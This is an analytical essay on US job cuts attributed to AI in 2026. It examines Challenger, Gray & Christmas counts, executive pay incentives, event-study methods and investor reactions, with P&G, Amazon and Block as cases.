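# Executive Incentives for AI-Driven Job Cuts and the Risks of Overconfidence in the Technology

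## What counts as an AI-driven job cut, and how many there are

An AI-driven job cut is one that the employer attributes at least partly to artificial intelligence. US employers announced 142,393 such cuts between January and November 2026, about a fifth of all the job cuts they announced. Early in the year, most of the companies that gave this reason were technology firms, but by November they also included a large insurer and a maker of detergent and diapers.

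The definition depends on what the employer says, so a cut can count as AI-driven even if AI does not yet do the work of the people who leave, never will, or had nothing to do with the decision. The same announcement can describe at least four different kinds of cut.

### Four kinds of cut

A company makes a realized cut when AI already does the work there and the company has checked that it does. In Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), Andy Challenger, an executive at the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, described a large company whose AI system answers employees' questions about the staff handbook and their benefits. If the company had tracked those questions for some months, found the answers reliable, and then closed the posts of the people who used to give them, that would have been a realized cut. Instead, its human resources staff spent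 the time on longer conversations with employees about their careers, so a company doesn't have to cut jobs even when its AI works.

An anticipatory cut is one that a company makes because it expects AI to do the work later. On November 19, 2026, the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble (P&G) told investors that it would shrink its product-supply workforce, the people who make and move its goods, by 20% to 30% by 2030. According to Morningstar's *P&G to Cut Up to 30% of Product-Supply Workers Amid Automation Push* (2026), P&G has worked on its supply-chain program for several years, so some of the automation is already in place. But the target includes posts whose work P&G has not yet automated, and the company has not said publicly which plants, countries or types of job will be affected. The announcement is therefore anticipatory, but if P&G closes each post only after the new system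 has run well without it, the cuts themselves will be realized ones.

AI-washing means attributing to AI a cut that the company made for other reasons. The market research firm Forrester also applies the term to layoffs made in premature anticipation of AI's benefits (Zillman, 2026, *‘AI-washing’ and ‘forever layoffs’*). The narrower sense is more useful here because it separates executives who know that AI is not the cause of a cut from those who may sincerely believe that its benefits will come soon.

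Amazon's 2025 job cuts show how easily layoffs can be wrongly attributed to AI. In June, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told staff in a memo that the company expected to need fewer corporate employees as AI made it more efficient. In October, Amazon announced 14,000 job cuts, which Jassy then attributed to culture and to the layers of organization that had built up over years of fast growth. By that account, Amazon would have been AI-washing if it had blamed the October cuts on AI. An outsider who had read only the memo would have got the cause wrong even though Amazon had not mislabeled the cuts.

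Finally, a company may cut staff to free cash for AI spending, even if AI can't do any of the work of the people who leave. Amazon, for example, expected capital expenditure of more than $200 billion in 2026, up 60% in a year, and Zillman reported that it was looking for savings wherever it could find them while it built data centers. Jassy did not give this as the reason for the layoffs. In Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026) for June, Andy Challenger described technology companies as automating roles and also "reallocating budgets toward new capabilities." To justify a cut like this, a company needs evidence that the AI investment will earn more than the staff did, which a successful chatbot trial would not provide.

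The same job cuts can be of more than one kind. P&G expects higher commodity costs to reduce its fiscal 2027 after-tax earnings by about $1.4 billion, and its job cuts are part of a plan to save up to $10 billion over four years. Sellers (2026), in *P&G's automation push puts up to 30% of supply jobs at risk*, concluded that automation and cost pressure both contributed. He also cited Brian Jacobsen, a strategist at a wealth management firm, who questioned how much of the $10 billion was new efficiency and how much merely offset higher energy and freight costs. Probably nobody outside P&G can tell, and people inside the company may never have had to work it out.

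### Who decides

P&G's investor day is a fair example of how large companies divide up such a decision. The head of product supply, Luc Reynaert, presented the workforce target, and the finance chief, Andre Schulten, presented the savings. The chief executive, Shailesh Jejurikar, described P&G as a company built for the future, with a database of 10 million consumer profiles and growing use of AI.

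Operations heads, finance chiefs and chief executives each look at something different. An operations head is closest to the work and best placed to know which systems run and which still need a person beside them. Reynaert told the same audience that success would depend heavily on workers with the skills to scale and optimize the new technology, which limits how fast he can let people go. A finance chief looks at the wage bill, where savings are easy to measure because they have a date and an amount. The losses from a bad cut, such as slower service or mistakes that an experienced employee would have caught, come later and appear under other headings, if anyone records them. A chief executive has to weigh the whole company against its rivals and answer to investors for it, usually at some distance from the tasks in question.

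The board of directors hires the chief executive, sets executive pay and approves the strategy, but it mostly sees what management shows it. By the time a plan reaches the board, the question of whether AI can do a particular job may be reduced to one line in a forecast. This is an example of what economists call an agency problem, in which managers make decisions on behalf of shareholders but have different incentives.

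### The Challenger count

The most widely quoted figures come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that helps dismissed employees find new work. Each month it adds up the job cuts that US-based employers have announced and sorts them by the reason given. Its annual totals go back to 1989, and it has tracked AI as a separate reason since 2023.

Employers announced 692,510 job cuts from January through November 2026, 41% fewer than in the same months of 2025 (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). But the cuts they attributed to AI rose by 160% to 142,393, or 21% of the total, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026).

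The contrast is real, but the total fell partly because the federal government's cuts had slowed. In 2025 the firm attributed 293,753 cuts to DOGE, the Trump administration's drive to shrink the federal government, and most of them came by April. The table excludes government employers from both years, based on the sector totals in Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026) and the assumption that government employers attributed no cuts to AI.

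| | Jan–Nov 2025 | Jan–Nov 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All announced cuts | 1,170,821 | 692,510 | −41% |
| Cuts attributed to AI | 54,694 | 142,393 | +160% |
| AI share of all cuts | 4.7% | 20.6% | |
| Cuts outside government | 862,730 | 668,716 | −22% |
| AI share outside government | 6.3% | 21.3% | |

Nearly three fifths of the fall comes from the end of one unusual episode in government. The AI share more than tripled even with that episode excluded.

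The monthly figures vary widely. Employers attributed 38,579 cuts to AI in May, only 1,265 in October, and 20,992 in November, or 28% of all cuts that month. May and November together account for 42% of the year's AI figure. A few large announcements can cause swings this big, and P&G's was probably one of them.

trend.at's *Procter & Gamble will bis 2030 durch Jobabbau 10 Mrd. sparen* (2026) reported that P&G had earlier put the number of employees in the affected areas at 52,000, spread over 35 countries. Cutting 20% to 30% of them would eliminate 10,400 to 15,600 jobs, not counting contractors. Challenger assigns each cut to the place of the layoff or to the company's headquarters, which for P&G is Cincinnati, Ohio. The Ohio total jumped to 15,790 in November, from 1,380 a year before, most likely because Challenger entered most or all of the P&G plan at once. If it did, and if it filed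 the plan under AI, P&G's target for 2030 makes up roughly half to three quarters of the November AI figure, and many of those "US" job cuts will fall on people in other countries.

This is because the firm counts announced cuts. CME Group (2026), the exchange operator, cautions users of the data that the count does not separate cuts due soon from cuts due years later, or layoffs from attrition, where a company does not replace people who leave. Some of the cuts are early retirements, and others may never happen.

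The reasons also come from the employers. Challenger doesn't check whether AI caused a cut, so its AI figure includes realized cuts, anticipatory cuts and AI-washing. The figures in the firm's 2025 table of reasons add up exactly to the year's total, which means each job is assigned only one reason. A cut with two causes, like P&G's, is therefore counted entirely under one of them.

For the same reasons, the figure can also be too low. In 2025 the firm classified 133,611 cuts as restructuring, 81,392 as cost-cutting and 20,219 as "Technological Update (possibly AI)." For another 21,918, the employer gave no reason. AI may have played a part in any of these, since an employer who prefers not to mention it can cite restructuring instead, and the cuts won't be counted as AI-driven. The count also omits jobs that companies cut in small batches, as CME Group notes. It also misses companies that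 stop hiring juniors because they expect AI to do the work, since a hiring freeze isn't announced as a job cut.

*List of Companies Announcing AI-Driven Layoffs* (Duarte, 2025), a tracker updated from company disclosures, earnings calls and press reports, put the number of people affected in 2026 at more than 170,000 by early October. Challenger's figure through the end of October was 121,401. The gap is a reasonable measure of how much the total depends on who classifies the cuts.

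Official statistics do not settle how many jobs have been cut because of AI, but they limit how large the number could plausibly be. Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reported that US payrolls shrank that month, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000 jobs, but that unemployment fell to 4%. New claims for unemployment benefits were at their lowest since 1969, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *P&G and Allstate tie job cuts to AI* (2026). Elena Magrini, an economist at the labor data firm Lightcast, told Human Resources Director in October that the data did not show AI replacing workers en masse. Individual companies may still have made bad decisions, since a firm can badly damage its customer service without affecting the national unemployment rate.

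The Challenger count is good evidence that employers now cite AI as a reason for job cuts far more often than they did a year ago. However, it doesn't reliably measure how many jobs AI has taken over, and it cannot show how many of the cuts came too early.

### The argument that firms cut too early

The case that many of them did come too early has six premises:

1. Executives gain personally from cutting staff.
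2. They expect investors to reward the cut.
3. Standing apart from other firms is risky for them.
4. They overrate what the technology can do.
5. Mistaken cuts are costly to undo.
6. Boards seldom demand proof that AI can do the work.

The conclusion is that firms cut more staff, and sooner, than their evidence supports. A stronger version is that some firms also risk their own survival by doing so.

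"Than their evidence supports" refers to what the company knew when it decided. A cut can be a gamble even if it turns out well because the technology happened to improve in time, and it can turn out badly even after a careful trial.

Pay, investors and the fear of standing apart could each lead an executive who judges the technology accurately to cut jobs early. Overrating the technology could lead to the same cuts at a company where nobody stands to gain from them. These causes are hard to tell apart from outside the company, but they call for different remedies. A good trial of the technology may change the mind of an executive who is honestly overconfident, but it will have much less effect on one whose bonus depends on headcount.

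Early job cuts are objectionable mainly because they are costly to undo. If a company could rehire the same people next month at the same wage, it could try an early cut at little cost. The premise about boards explains why nobody stops the cut, since directors have the authority to ask for proof first.

Even if all six premises are true, the conclusion does not strictly follow. Executives also have reasons not to cut, including damage to morale and the difficulty of running a department with fewer people, and the conclusion holds only if the incentives to cut are stronger. A general incentive to cut staff also cannot explain the Challenger figures, because it would apply to cuts of every kind, yet announced cuts outside government fell by 22% in the year that AI-attributed cuts more than doubled. The explanation must involve AI in particular, whether executives now believe that it can do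 the work or have found that it makes a better reason to give.

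## How pay and internal goals favor cutting

Whether executives gain personally from cutting staff depends largely on how companies pay them. The agency problem between managers and shareholders matters mainly because shareholders can't see everything managers see. Shareholders mostly see a profit figure, so they reward profit. To reward only the cuts that made sense, they would need to check whether AI really did the work of the people a company let go.

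A US chief executive typically receives a salary, an annual bonus and share awards that vest, or become the executive's to keep, after several years. In bonus plans that mix financial goals with others, such as safety or customer satisfaction, the financial goals usually carry 70% to 75% of the weight, according to *What Companies Reward*, a 2026 overview of US incentive plans. Long-term awards depend mainly on shareholder return, profit and revenue.

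### What a bonus and a share award each reward

Many companies base bonuses on "adjusted" profit, which differs from the profit in the audited accounts because it leaves out items that management regards as one-offs. Hamid, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *Executive Compensation Reminders for Public Companies*, write that most companies set some rules in advance for what to leave out, and give restructuring charges as an example. Severance can make up most of such a charge. In 2026 the audience measurement firm Comscore announced a plan to save up to $25 million a year. PPC Land reported that Comscore expected exit costs of $7 million to $9 million, nearly all of it severance and related payments, and that it intended to exclude certain charges from its adjusted results. The accounting is the same whether or not the cut involves AI.

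Boards have a respectable reason to shield chief executives' pay from restructuring charges. A restructuring costs money up front but may help the company for years, so docking the bonus could deter a worthwhile one. *The Effect of Restructuring Charges on Executives Cash Compensation* (Dechow, Huson and Sloan, 1994) examined 182 restructuring charges at 91 Fortune 500 firms between 1982 and 1989 and found that boards shielded chief executives' cash pay even though the written bonus plans did not require it. *Restructuring Charges and CEO Cash Compensation* (Adut, Cready and Lopez, 2003) later found that the shielding was only partial after accounting for the general growth in executives' pay.

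Suppose a company has revenue of $1,000 million and costs of $900 million, including $400 million of payroll. Its chief executive expects AI to take over some of the work and cuts payroll by 10%. Operating profit rises from $100 million to $140 million. The company also pays $20 million in severance, which the bonus plan excludes. The next year, customers who got slow or wrong answers leave, and the company loses $50 million of profit. It may win them back within the year or go on losing $50 million every year.

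Suppose a chief executive's bonus is $1 million when adjusted profit is $100 million, and rises or falls by $25,000 for each $1 million above or below that. The chief executive also holds shares that vest after five years. Their value will be proportional to profit at that time, and they will be worth $5 million if profit is still $100 million.

| | No cut | Cut, loss in year 2 only | Cut, loss every year from year 2 |
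|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 adjusted profit | $100m | $140m | $140m |
| Year 1 profit after severance | $100m | $120m | $120m |
| Year 2 profit | $100m | $90m | $90m |
| Profit in each of years 3 to 5 | $100m | $140m | $90m |
| Five-year profit after severance | $500m | $630m | $480m |
| Year 1 bonus | $1m | $2m | $2m |
| Share award after year 5 | $5m | $7m | $4.5m |

The first year's bonus doubles whether the damage is temporary or permanent, so it rewards the cut regardless of the odds. The share award gains $2 million if the damage is temporary and loses $0.5 million if it is permanent. An executive who received only the shares would expect to gain from the cut if the chance of temporary damage was above one in five, and would have good reason to find out the odds first.

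Most executives get both bonuses and shares. If the damage is permanent, the chief executive gains $1 million in extra bonus and loses $0.5 million on the shares, for a net gain of $0.5 million. Bonuses that are $250,000 lower in each of the next four years would turn this into a $0.5 million loss, but only if the chief executive is still there and the board has kept the profit target at $100 million. If the board lowers the target to fit the company's new circumstances, the chief executive gains from a cut that cost shareholders money.

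Excluding severance matters less here than timing, because the first bonus would still be $1.5 million if the board counted severance. But the exclusion does hide a loss. If the damage is permanent, adjusted profit totals $500 million over the five years, the same as without the cut, while shareholders are $20 million worse off.

The company would not get the bonus back either. Hamid and colleagues describe how US rules now require listed companies to have policies for recovering pay after a restatement of the accounts, but in this example nobody has misstated anything.

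The cut may still be a good one. If the damage is temporary, shareholders gain $130 million over five years, and a bonus that pushed a reluctant executive to make the cut helped them. The problem is that the one-year bonus pays the same whether or not the damage is temporary.

Some evidence suggests that executives also benefit from the adjustments themselves. In *Why Do Large Positive Non-GAAP Earnings Adjustments Predict Abnormally High CEO Pay?*, Guest, Kothari and Pozen (2023) studied S&P 500 companies whose adjusted earnings were well above their official ones. Their chief executives received 5% to 20% more in total pay than expected, or roughly $600,000 to $2.4 million more, and the companies performed worse than others. However, the study covered adjustments of every kind, and chief executives at companies that made small ones were not paid more than expected. Guest and colleagues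 concluded that most executive pay probably still rewards skill and performance.

### What happened to pay after layoffs

The example shows what a plan could reward. Several studies, all from before companies began to cite AI as a reason for job cuts, examined what executives actually received.

In the mid-1990s the Institute for Policy Studies, a Washington think tank, found pay data for 20 heads of companies that led in layoffs. In an unadjusted comparison, their salary and bonus rose by 13.6% on average, against 10.4% for top executives in general.

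Hallock (1998), in *Layoffs, Top Executive Pay, and Firm Performance*, also found that firms that had announced layoffs in the previous year paid their chief executives more and gave them larger percentage raises. But large firms announce layoffs more often and also pay their chief executives more, so a pay gap would appear even if boards never rewarded layoffs. When Hallock used firm fixed effects, which in effect compare each firm with itself in years with and without layoffs, the pay premium disappeared.

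A later study by Jeffrey Brookman, Saeyoung Chang and Craig Rennie did find a premium. It looked at 229 firms that laid off employees at least once between 1993 and 1999. In the year after a layoff, their chief executives received 22.8% more in total pay than those at firms without layoffs, according to the University of Arkansas' *Layoffs and CEO Compensation*. The gap came from stock-based pay, which was 19.6% higher in the year of the layoff and 42.6% higher a year later. Rennie interpreted this as boards rewarding decisions that had created value, citing higher operating income and a typical labor saving of at least $65 million. Hallock's objection may apply to some of the gap, since the study compares different firms. Stock is also an odd reward for a hasty cut, because its eventual value depends partly on how the company does afterwards.

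Scott Bentley, Ingrid Fulmer and Rebecca Kehoe studied 140 S&P 500 firms in financial services, consumer staples and information technology from 1992 to 2014. Binghamton University's *CEOs paid less than peers more likely to engage in layoffs* reported that chief executives with below-peer pay were four times more likely to announce a layoff, after adjustment for company size, performance and industry conditions. The effect nearly vanished when pay was close to that of peers. This pattern suggests a personal motive more strongly than a general link between layoffs and high pay does. Bentley noted that a layoff is one of the easiest ways for a chief executive to try to earn more, since it usually needs no approval from shareholders, the board or regulators.

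Layoffs did not always raise the chief executive's pay, however. Pay generally rose the following year when performance had also improved, and in most cases where the company and its shareholders did not benefit, neither did the chief executive. ROI-NJ's *Study: ‘Underpaid’ CEOs 4x more likely to order layoffs* (2018) put the average increase at $600,000. So boards were paying for better results, or at least for results that looked better within a year. In the example above, the savings appear within a year, but some of the damage comes later.

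*CEO Social Preferences and Layoffs* (Guenzel, Hamilton and Malmendier, 2023) provides the best evidence against the premise that pay and internal goals favor cutting. It uses more than 12,000 layoff announcements by US public companies from 2002 to early 2020 to examine what happened when a chief executive left because of death or illness, which is close to a random event. Under the successor, the yearly probability of layoffs rose by five to ten percentage points compared with unaffected firms, and investors welcomed those layoffs. The previous chief executives seem to have been cutting less than shareholders would have liked.

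Guenzel and colleagues attribute this to personal ties. Chief executives cut less the longer they had been in the job, and long-serving ones were especially reluctant to cut near headquarters or during the holidays. Layoffs made while the industry was in distress were also associated with earlier death for the chief executive, by about as much as being two years older.

This doesn't fit well with the idea that executives are eager to cut jobs for the money. Pay may still have an effect, because a bonus could encourage executives to cut while their conscience holds them back, as these figures suggest it often did. It's less clear that conscience would hold them back now. *One reason CEOs tie layoffs to AI?* (Brady, 2026) describes a dinner of chief executives in New York at which one guest said, "I'd rather focus on AI than falling demand." Executives may find a layoff easier to make if they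 can present it as preparation for the future instead of having to admit a mistake. That is a guess, but a study of layoffs that ends in 2020 can't rule it out.

### AI goals in pay plans

Unlike bonuses based on profit, bonuses for replacing people with AI could help explain why job cuts attributed to AI rose while other cuts fell, but they appear to be very rare.

Haggerty's *AI in Incentive Plans* covers about 2,500 proxy statements filed in 2026, the documents in which US public companies disclose executive pay. The pay consultancy Pearl Meyer found that 58 companies, or 2%, included AI in executive incentives in any form. Only 12% of those, about seven companies, had an explicit AI measure. The consultancy WTW found a higher share, 8%, in a sample of S&P 500 companies, according to Corporate Board Member's *The AI Value-Capture Imperative*. The largest companies may be further along.

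The chipmaker Qorvo came closest to paying executives for job cuts. Batish and Gordon found in *AI as a Performance Metric* that its fiscal 2025 plan gave a 20% weight to exploring and deploying AI tools to raise productivity, with the stated purpose of improving efficiency and reducing costs. The goal was part of the long-term plan, but Qorvo measured it annually. Executives could still meet it without dismissing anyone. At Juniper Networks, which makes networking equipment, the AI goal was about winning business and had a 10% weight. Ralph Lauren planned to replace citizenship and sustainability measures with AI measures to encourage its executives to learn about the technology.

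Haggerty found that most of these companies reward adoption and training, and that few tie pay to financial results from AI. Pay tied to deployment does not reward executives for cutting jobs, but it can reward them for rolling out tools that hardly anyone uses.

The indirect incentive, through profit, is probably more important. Haggerty suggests that many companies expect AI's benefits to appear in the financial measures they already use, and that most expect productivity and cost savings before revenue growth. Corporate Board Member cited a global survey in which 56% of chief executives had yet to see significant financial benefits from AI. Such executives have spent heavily on AI with little improvement in the measures that determine their bonuses. Cutting payroll improves those measures quickly, and the savings can then look like a return on the AI investment.

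### Goals that count employees

Executives also work toward company goals that are not known to affect anyone's bonus. Several of these goals measure financial results per employee. Estrada (2026), in *Why Block’s COO is tracking ‘gross profit per employee’*, reported that the payments company Block earned about $500,000 of gross profit per employee in 2019, $750,000 in 2024 and $1 million in 2025. Block expected about $2 million in 2026, after cutting 4,000 jobs, nearly half its workforce.

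Amrita Ahuja, Block's finance and operations chief, credited AI tools and said that output per engineer had risen 40% since September 2025. The increase in gross profit per employee up to 2025 may well reflect that, but the doubling in 2026 mostly does not. Block forecast gross profit growth of 18%, which would have raised the figure from $1 million to $1.18 million with an unchanged workforce, and the rest of the increase comes from dividing gross profit by fewer employees.

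Any ratio of this kind has the same weakness. If the company in the example has 4,000 employees, cutting 10% of them raises its revenue per employee from $250,000 to about $278,000 as soon as they leave, before AI has done any of their work. The ratio falls again only if the company loses customers.

Standard Chartered, a British bank, aims to raise income per employee by roughly 20% by 2028 and to cut more than 15% of its corporate function roles by 2030, Banking Dive reported. Tim Walsh, who heads the accounting firm KPMG in the US, prefers a measure he calls labor cost margin, which tracks how much of the cost of a piece of work is labor and how much is technology. In Lichtenberg (2026), *CEOs are using one number in the AI age*, Walsh agreed that every chief executive is under pressure to improve it.

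A company can also improve such ratios by growing. Walsh expected to handle far more work and said that KPMG's headcount was not down. In KPMG's survey of 100 chief executives, 55% expected AI to lead them to hire more over the next year. The freight broker C.H. Robinson said in its *Annual Report 2025* that it aimed to "decouple headcount from volume growth," and reported a productivity gain of more than 40% since the end of 2022. But an executive who has to hit a ratio by a certain date will find it easier to cut jobs, because management can do that on its own, whereas growth depends on customers.

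None of the plans in the pay surveys above ties pay to revenue per employee or headcount. Haggerty thinks pay committees may shift toward measures such as productivity per employee. If they do, they will be tying executives' pay to a measure that improves as soon as employees leave.

### Cuts as a message to the remaining staff

Executives may want more than savings from an AI-driven job cut. Brady argued that talk of AI and job cuts motivates the remaining employees to learn the technology: "Tying it to job cuts is code for telling everyone to learn it." An executive with this motive benefits from attributing a cut to AI even if AI had little to do with it, and does not need proof that AI can do the work of the people who left.

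Brady's evidence is conversation at one dinner, so it shows that executives are discussing the idea but not how many act on it. Eric Vaughan, the chief executive of the software company IgniteTech, did act on something like it. He laid off almost 80% of the staff because they would not adopt AI, rather than because it had replaced them. He told Fortune that this was extremely difficult but that he would do it again.

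A gentler way to get people to use AI is to pay them for it. The marketing software company Omnisend offers quarterly raises to employees who use AI to improve business results. *Reward or threat?* (Lazzaro, 2026) reports that just over half of the company's 246 employees qualified in the first quarter of the scheme, for raises of 2% to 4%. At the company in the example, a 3% raise for half the staff would cost about $6 million a year, less than a third of the severance bill. It would also give employees a reason to share what they learn instead of keeping it to themselves because they expect AI to replace them.

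### When executives bear the later costs

The strongest reply to the first premise is that many executives have too much of their own wealth in the company to gain from a bad cut. If the five-year share award in the example were $15 million instead of $5 million, permanent damage would cost the chief executive $1.5 million, more than the extra bonus in the first year.

Investors' advisers have been pushing in this direction. Hamid and colleagues describe how Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), which advises large investors on how to vote, now compares pay with performance over five years instead of three. ISS also no longer objects to awards that depend only on the passage of time, as long as executives must wait at least five years in total before they can sell them.

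This considerably weakens the premise for chief executives paid mostly in shares of that kind. It weakens it less for those who expect to leave soon, if they can sell their shares when they go, and Hamid and colleagues note that turnover among chief executives reached a record in 2024. A share award also discourages harmful decisions only to the extent that the share price reflects the damage by the time the shares vest. Companies that set AI goals put them mostly in the annual bonus.

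A company can also tie executives' pay to measures that reveal the harm from layoffs sooner. Surveys detect a fall in morale long before the loss of specialists affects profit. ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, had a year of layoffs and a drop in morale. Arshad (2026) reported in *ASML’s CEO is putting his paycheck on the line for employee morale* that its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, has now tied executives' pay to employee satisfaction.

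Ownership affects executives' incentives beyond the terms of any pay plan. Guest and colleagues draw on a theory in which executives can extract excess pay only when a company lacks a dominant shareholder to keep them in check. Brady cites research by the International Monetary Fund and Deloitte that public companies resort to layoffs sooner than private ones. The agency problem would predict this, but public companies also differ from private ones in other ways.

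A founder with a large stake bears more of the loss from a bad cut than a hired manager would. But founders also make deep cuts, as Jack Dorsey did at Block, which he co-founded and runs. If Block's cut turns out to be a mistake, the reason is more likely to be an honest misjudgment of what AI can do than a badly designed bonus.

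## How investors react to AI-related layoffs

Many chief executives hold shares in their own company, so they gain directly from a job cut that raises the share price. The second premise of the argument is that they expect AI-driven cuts to do this. That expectation would lead to early cuts even if it were mistaken and shares usually fell after such cuts. How share prices have reacted is therefore a separate question from how executives expect them to react.

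### How an event study works

Economists measure how investors react to a layoff announcement with an event study, which compares the share's actual return with the return it would probably have earned without the news. The difference is called the abnormal return. Economists use it because share prices also move with the wider market, so a rise on the day of the announcement may have nothing to do with the layoffs.

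The researcher starts by estimating how the share normally moves with the market, using daily returns from before the announcement:

$$R_{i,t} = \alpha_i + \beta_i R_{m,t} + \varepsilon_{i,t}$$

Here $R_{i,t}$ is the return on company *i*'s share on day *t*, and $R_{m,t}$ is the market's return that day. $\alpha_i$ is the share's typical return when the market does not move, $\beta_i$ is how strongly the share responds when the market moves, and $\varepsilon_{i,t}$ is the part of the return that these terms do not explain. *The Price of Permission* (2026), which includes an event study of changes in stock-index eligibility, estimates $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ from the trading days between 250 and 30 days before the event. Stopping a few weeks early keeps rumors about the announcement from distorting the estimates.

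The researcher then subtracts the expected return from the actual one:

$$AR_{i,t} = R_{i,t} - (\hat{\alpha}_i + \hat{\beta}_i R_{m,t})$$

Adding up the abnormal returns over the event window, often a few days around the announcement, gives the cumulative abnormal return (CAR) for one company. Averaging across all *N* companies shows whether the event moved the group as a whole, which is how *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) explains this last step:

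$$\overline{CAR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=\tau_1}^{\tau_2} AR_{i,t}$$

Suppose a company has an $\alpha$ of zero and a $\beta$ of 1.2. On the day it announces layoffs, the market rises 1% and its share price rises 4%. The expected return is 1.2%, so the abnormal return is 2.8%. The next day the market falls 0.5% and the share price falls 1.6%. The expected return is −0.6%, so the abnormal return is −1.0%, and the two-day total is 1.8%. If two other companies have two-day totals of −3.0% and −0.6%, the average for the three is −0.6%.

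An event study adjusts for the market's movement but not for other news about the company. Companies often announce layoffs together with their quarterly results, and an event study of the layoffs then attributes the whole reaction to the layoffs.

### What shares did after layoff announcements

*Goldman Sachs expects layoffs to keep rising* (Clifford, 2025) reports that, in the past, a company's shares tended to rise when it presented layoffs as a strategic restructuring and to fall when it blamed declining sales or rising costs. Goldman Sachs analysts found that this had changed by December 2025. Most of the recent increase in layoff announcements came from companies that gave benign reasons, such as restructuring driven by automation, yet their shares fell by 2% on average, and shares of companies that cited restructuring fell even more.

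Goldman's analysts concluded that investors did not believe the companies. Capital spending, debt and interest costs had grown faster that year at companies that announced layoffs than at comparable companies in the same industries, and profits had grown more slowly. The layoffs might therefore have been a way to pay for rising interest and offset weak profits. Clifford does not report how many days the 2% covers or whether Goldman subtracted the market's movement, so the figure may not be an abnormal return.

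Academic research from before the AI boom describes past investor reactions to layoffs as less favorable than Clifford does. Kevin Hallock's 1998 study of layoffs and executive pay found that share prices fell slightly in response to layoff announcements. In *The Changing Relationship between Job Loss Announcements and Stock Prices*, Farber and Hallock (2009) found that the reaction at large US companies became less negative between 1970 and 1999. One explanation they considered was that companies were cutting jobs more often to become efficient and less often because demand had fallen. But investors do sometimes welcome layoffs, as Guenzel and colleagues found.

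A fall in the share price does not show that a layoff was a mistake. Suppose investors value a company at $100 a share, but its managers know that sales are weakening and that it is worth only $90 without layoffs, or $95 with them. When the company announces layoffs, investors infer that something is wrong, and the price drops from $100 to $95. The layoffs created $5 of value, but an event study would record a 5% loss. If this happened at the companies Goldman studied, their executives may have been right to cut jobs, and their only mistake may have been expecting investors to accept the explanation.

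The other widely reported figure from 2026 is weaker evidence. TechNews' *「AI 降本」淪票房毒藥？* (2026) reported that CNBC had followed 23 S&P 500 companies that linked layoffs to AI. Shares in 13 of them (56%) had fallen since the announcement, by an average of 25%. The other ten would have had to gain about a third on average for the whole group to break even.

CNBC compared raw share prices with those in mid-May rather than conducting an event study, so the periods differ between companies and the price changes reflect everything else that happened in between. Market Briefs, a financial newsletter, pointed to tariffs, higher costs from the Iran war and the continuing correction of pandemic overhiring. Nike's shares fell, but tariffs could easily have mattered more to a shoe company than anything it said about AI. The newsletter also noted that companies such as Alphabet did better when investors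 saw them using AI to increase revenue.

A larger study supports the same conclusion as Goldman's. Ma (2026) reported in *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* that the average return around announcements of AI-related layoffs was close to zero. On average, investors do not seem to reward AI-driven job cuts, though they may still reward the ones they find convincing.

### Block's announcement and its share price

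The best-known case of investors rewarding AI-related layoffs is the payments company Block, which announced on February 26, 2026, that it would go from over 10,000 employees to just under 6,000. "A significantly smaller team, using the tools we're building, can do more," Jack Dorsey wrote in Block's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter*. The shares closed at $54.53 that day and rose about 26% in after-hours trading, to nearly $69. They were still up more than 20% before the market opened the next morning, according to *Jack Dorsey lays off 40% of Block* (Kurtenbach, 2026).

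A normal day's market movement could account for only a small part of such a rise, so nearly all of it was an abnormal return. What caused it is harder to say, because the letter contained several pieces of news:

- Block was cutting more than 4,000 jobs and attributed this to AI.
- Gross profit for the quarter was 24% higher than a year earlier and above the company's own forecast.
- Block now expected gross profit to grow by 18% in 2026, up from the 17% it had forecast at its investor day.
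- It raised its 2026 forecast for adjusted operating income to $3.20 billion, 54% more than in 2025.

The previous quarter's results probably explain little of the jump. Zacks, an investment research firm, reported that adjusted earnings per share only matched analysts' estimates and that revenue fell slightly short. The gross profit forecast for the year also changed only slightly, by roughly $100 million.

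The forecast for adjusted operating income was a bigger change, but it already included savings from the layoffs. In Block's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Earnings Call*, its finance chief, Amrita Ahuja, said the new guidance reflected both growth and a smaller cost structure. Block earned $2.08 billion of adjusted operating income in 2025, about 20% of gross profit. At the same margin, the growth it expected in gross profit would have added about $0.37 billion in 2026. The remaining increase, roughly $0.75 billion, comes from a wider margin, which includes savings on staff and any other savings. Block's margin had already widened by two percentage points in 2025 without a cut on this scale.

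The savings alone could have justified most of the jump. A 20% rise was worth about $6.7 billion to Block's shareholders. If each of the 4,000 employees cost $200,000 a year, Block would save $800 million a year, or about $600 million after tax. A permanent saving of that size would be worth $6 billion to an investor who wants a 10% annual return. However, this assumes that Block would lose no customers and never have to rehire anyone. It also leaves out the restructuring charge, which Block estimated at $450 million to $500 million, according to Saini (2026) in *Jack Dorsey’s Block to cut over 4,000 jobs as AI use expands*. Block's forecast of adjusted operating income also excludes that charge.

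The layoffs therefore probably caused much of the jump, as the analysts Kurtenbach cited also thought. But investors may have been reacting to lower costs rather than to AI. If Dorsey had blamed overhiring and forecast the same profit, the shares might have risen just as much. The price also reflected only what investors expected that night, before anyone could know whether 6,000 people could run the company.

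### Why executives may still expect a reward

Suppose ten companies announce AI-driven job cuts. Shares in nine of them fall 2%, and shares in the tenth rise 20%. The average return is only 0.2%, and an executive who made such a cut would most likely see the shares fall. But the company that gained 20% makes the news, and people judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example, an error psychologists call the availability heuristic.

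Block's share-price jump was easy to remember because its founder announced the job cut himself on X, in plain terms, and the shares rose within hours. That evening, Reuters reported that investors had been "rewarding companies that show AI-driven cost savings." Goldman had reported the opposite two months earlier, but its average of −2% across many companies was less memorable.

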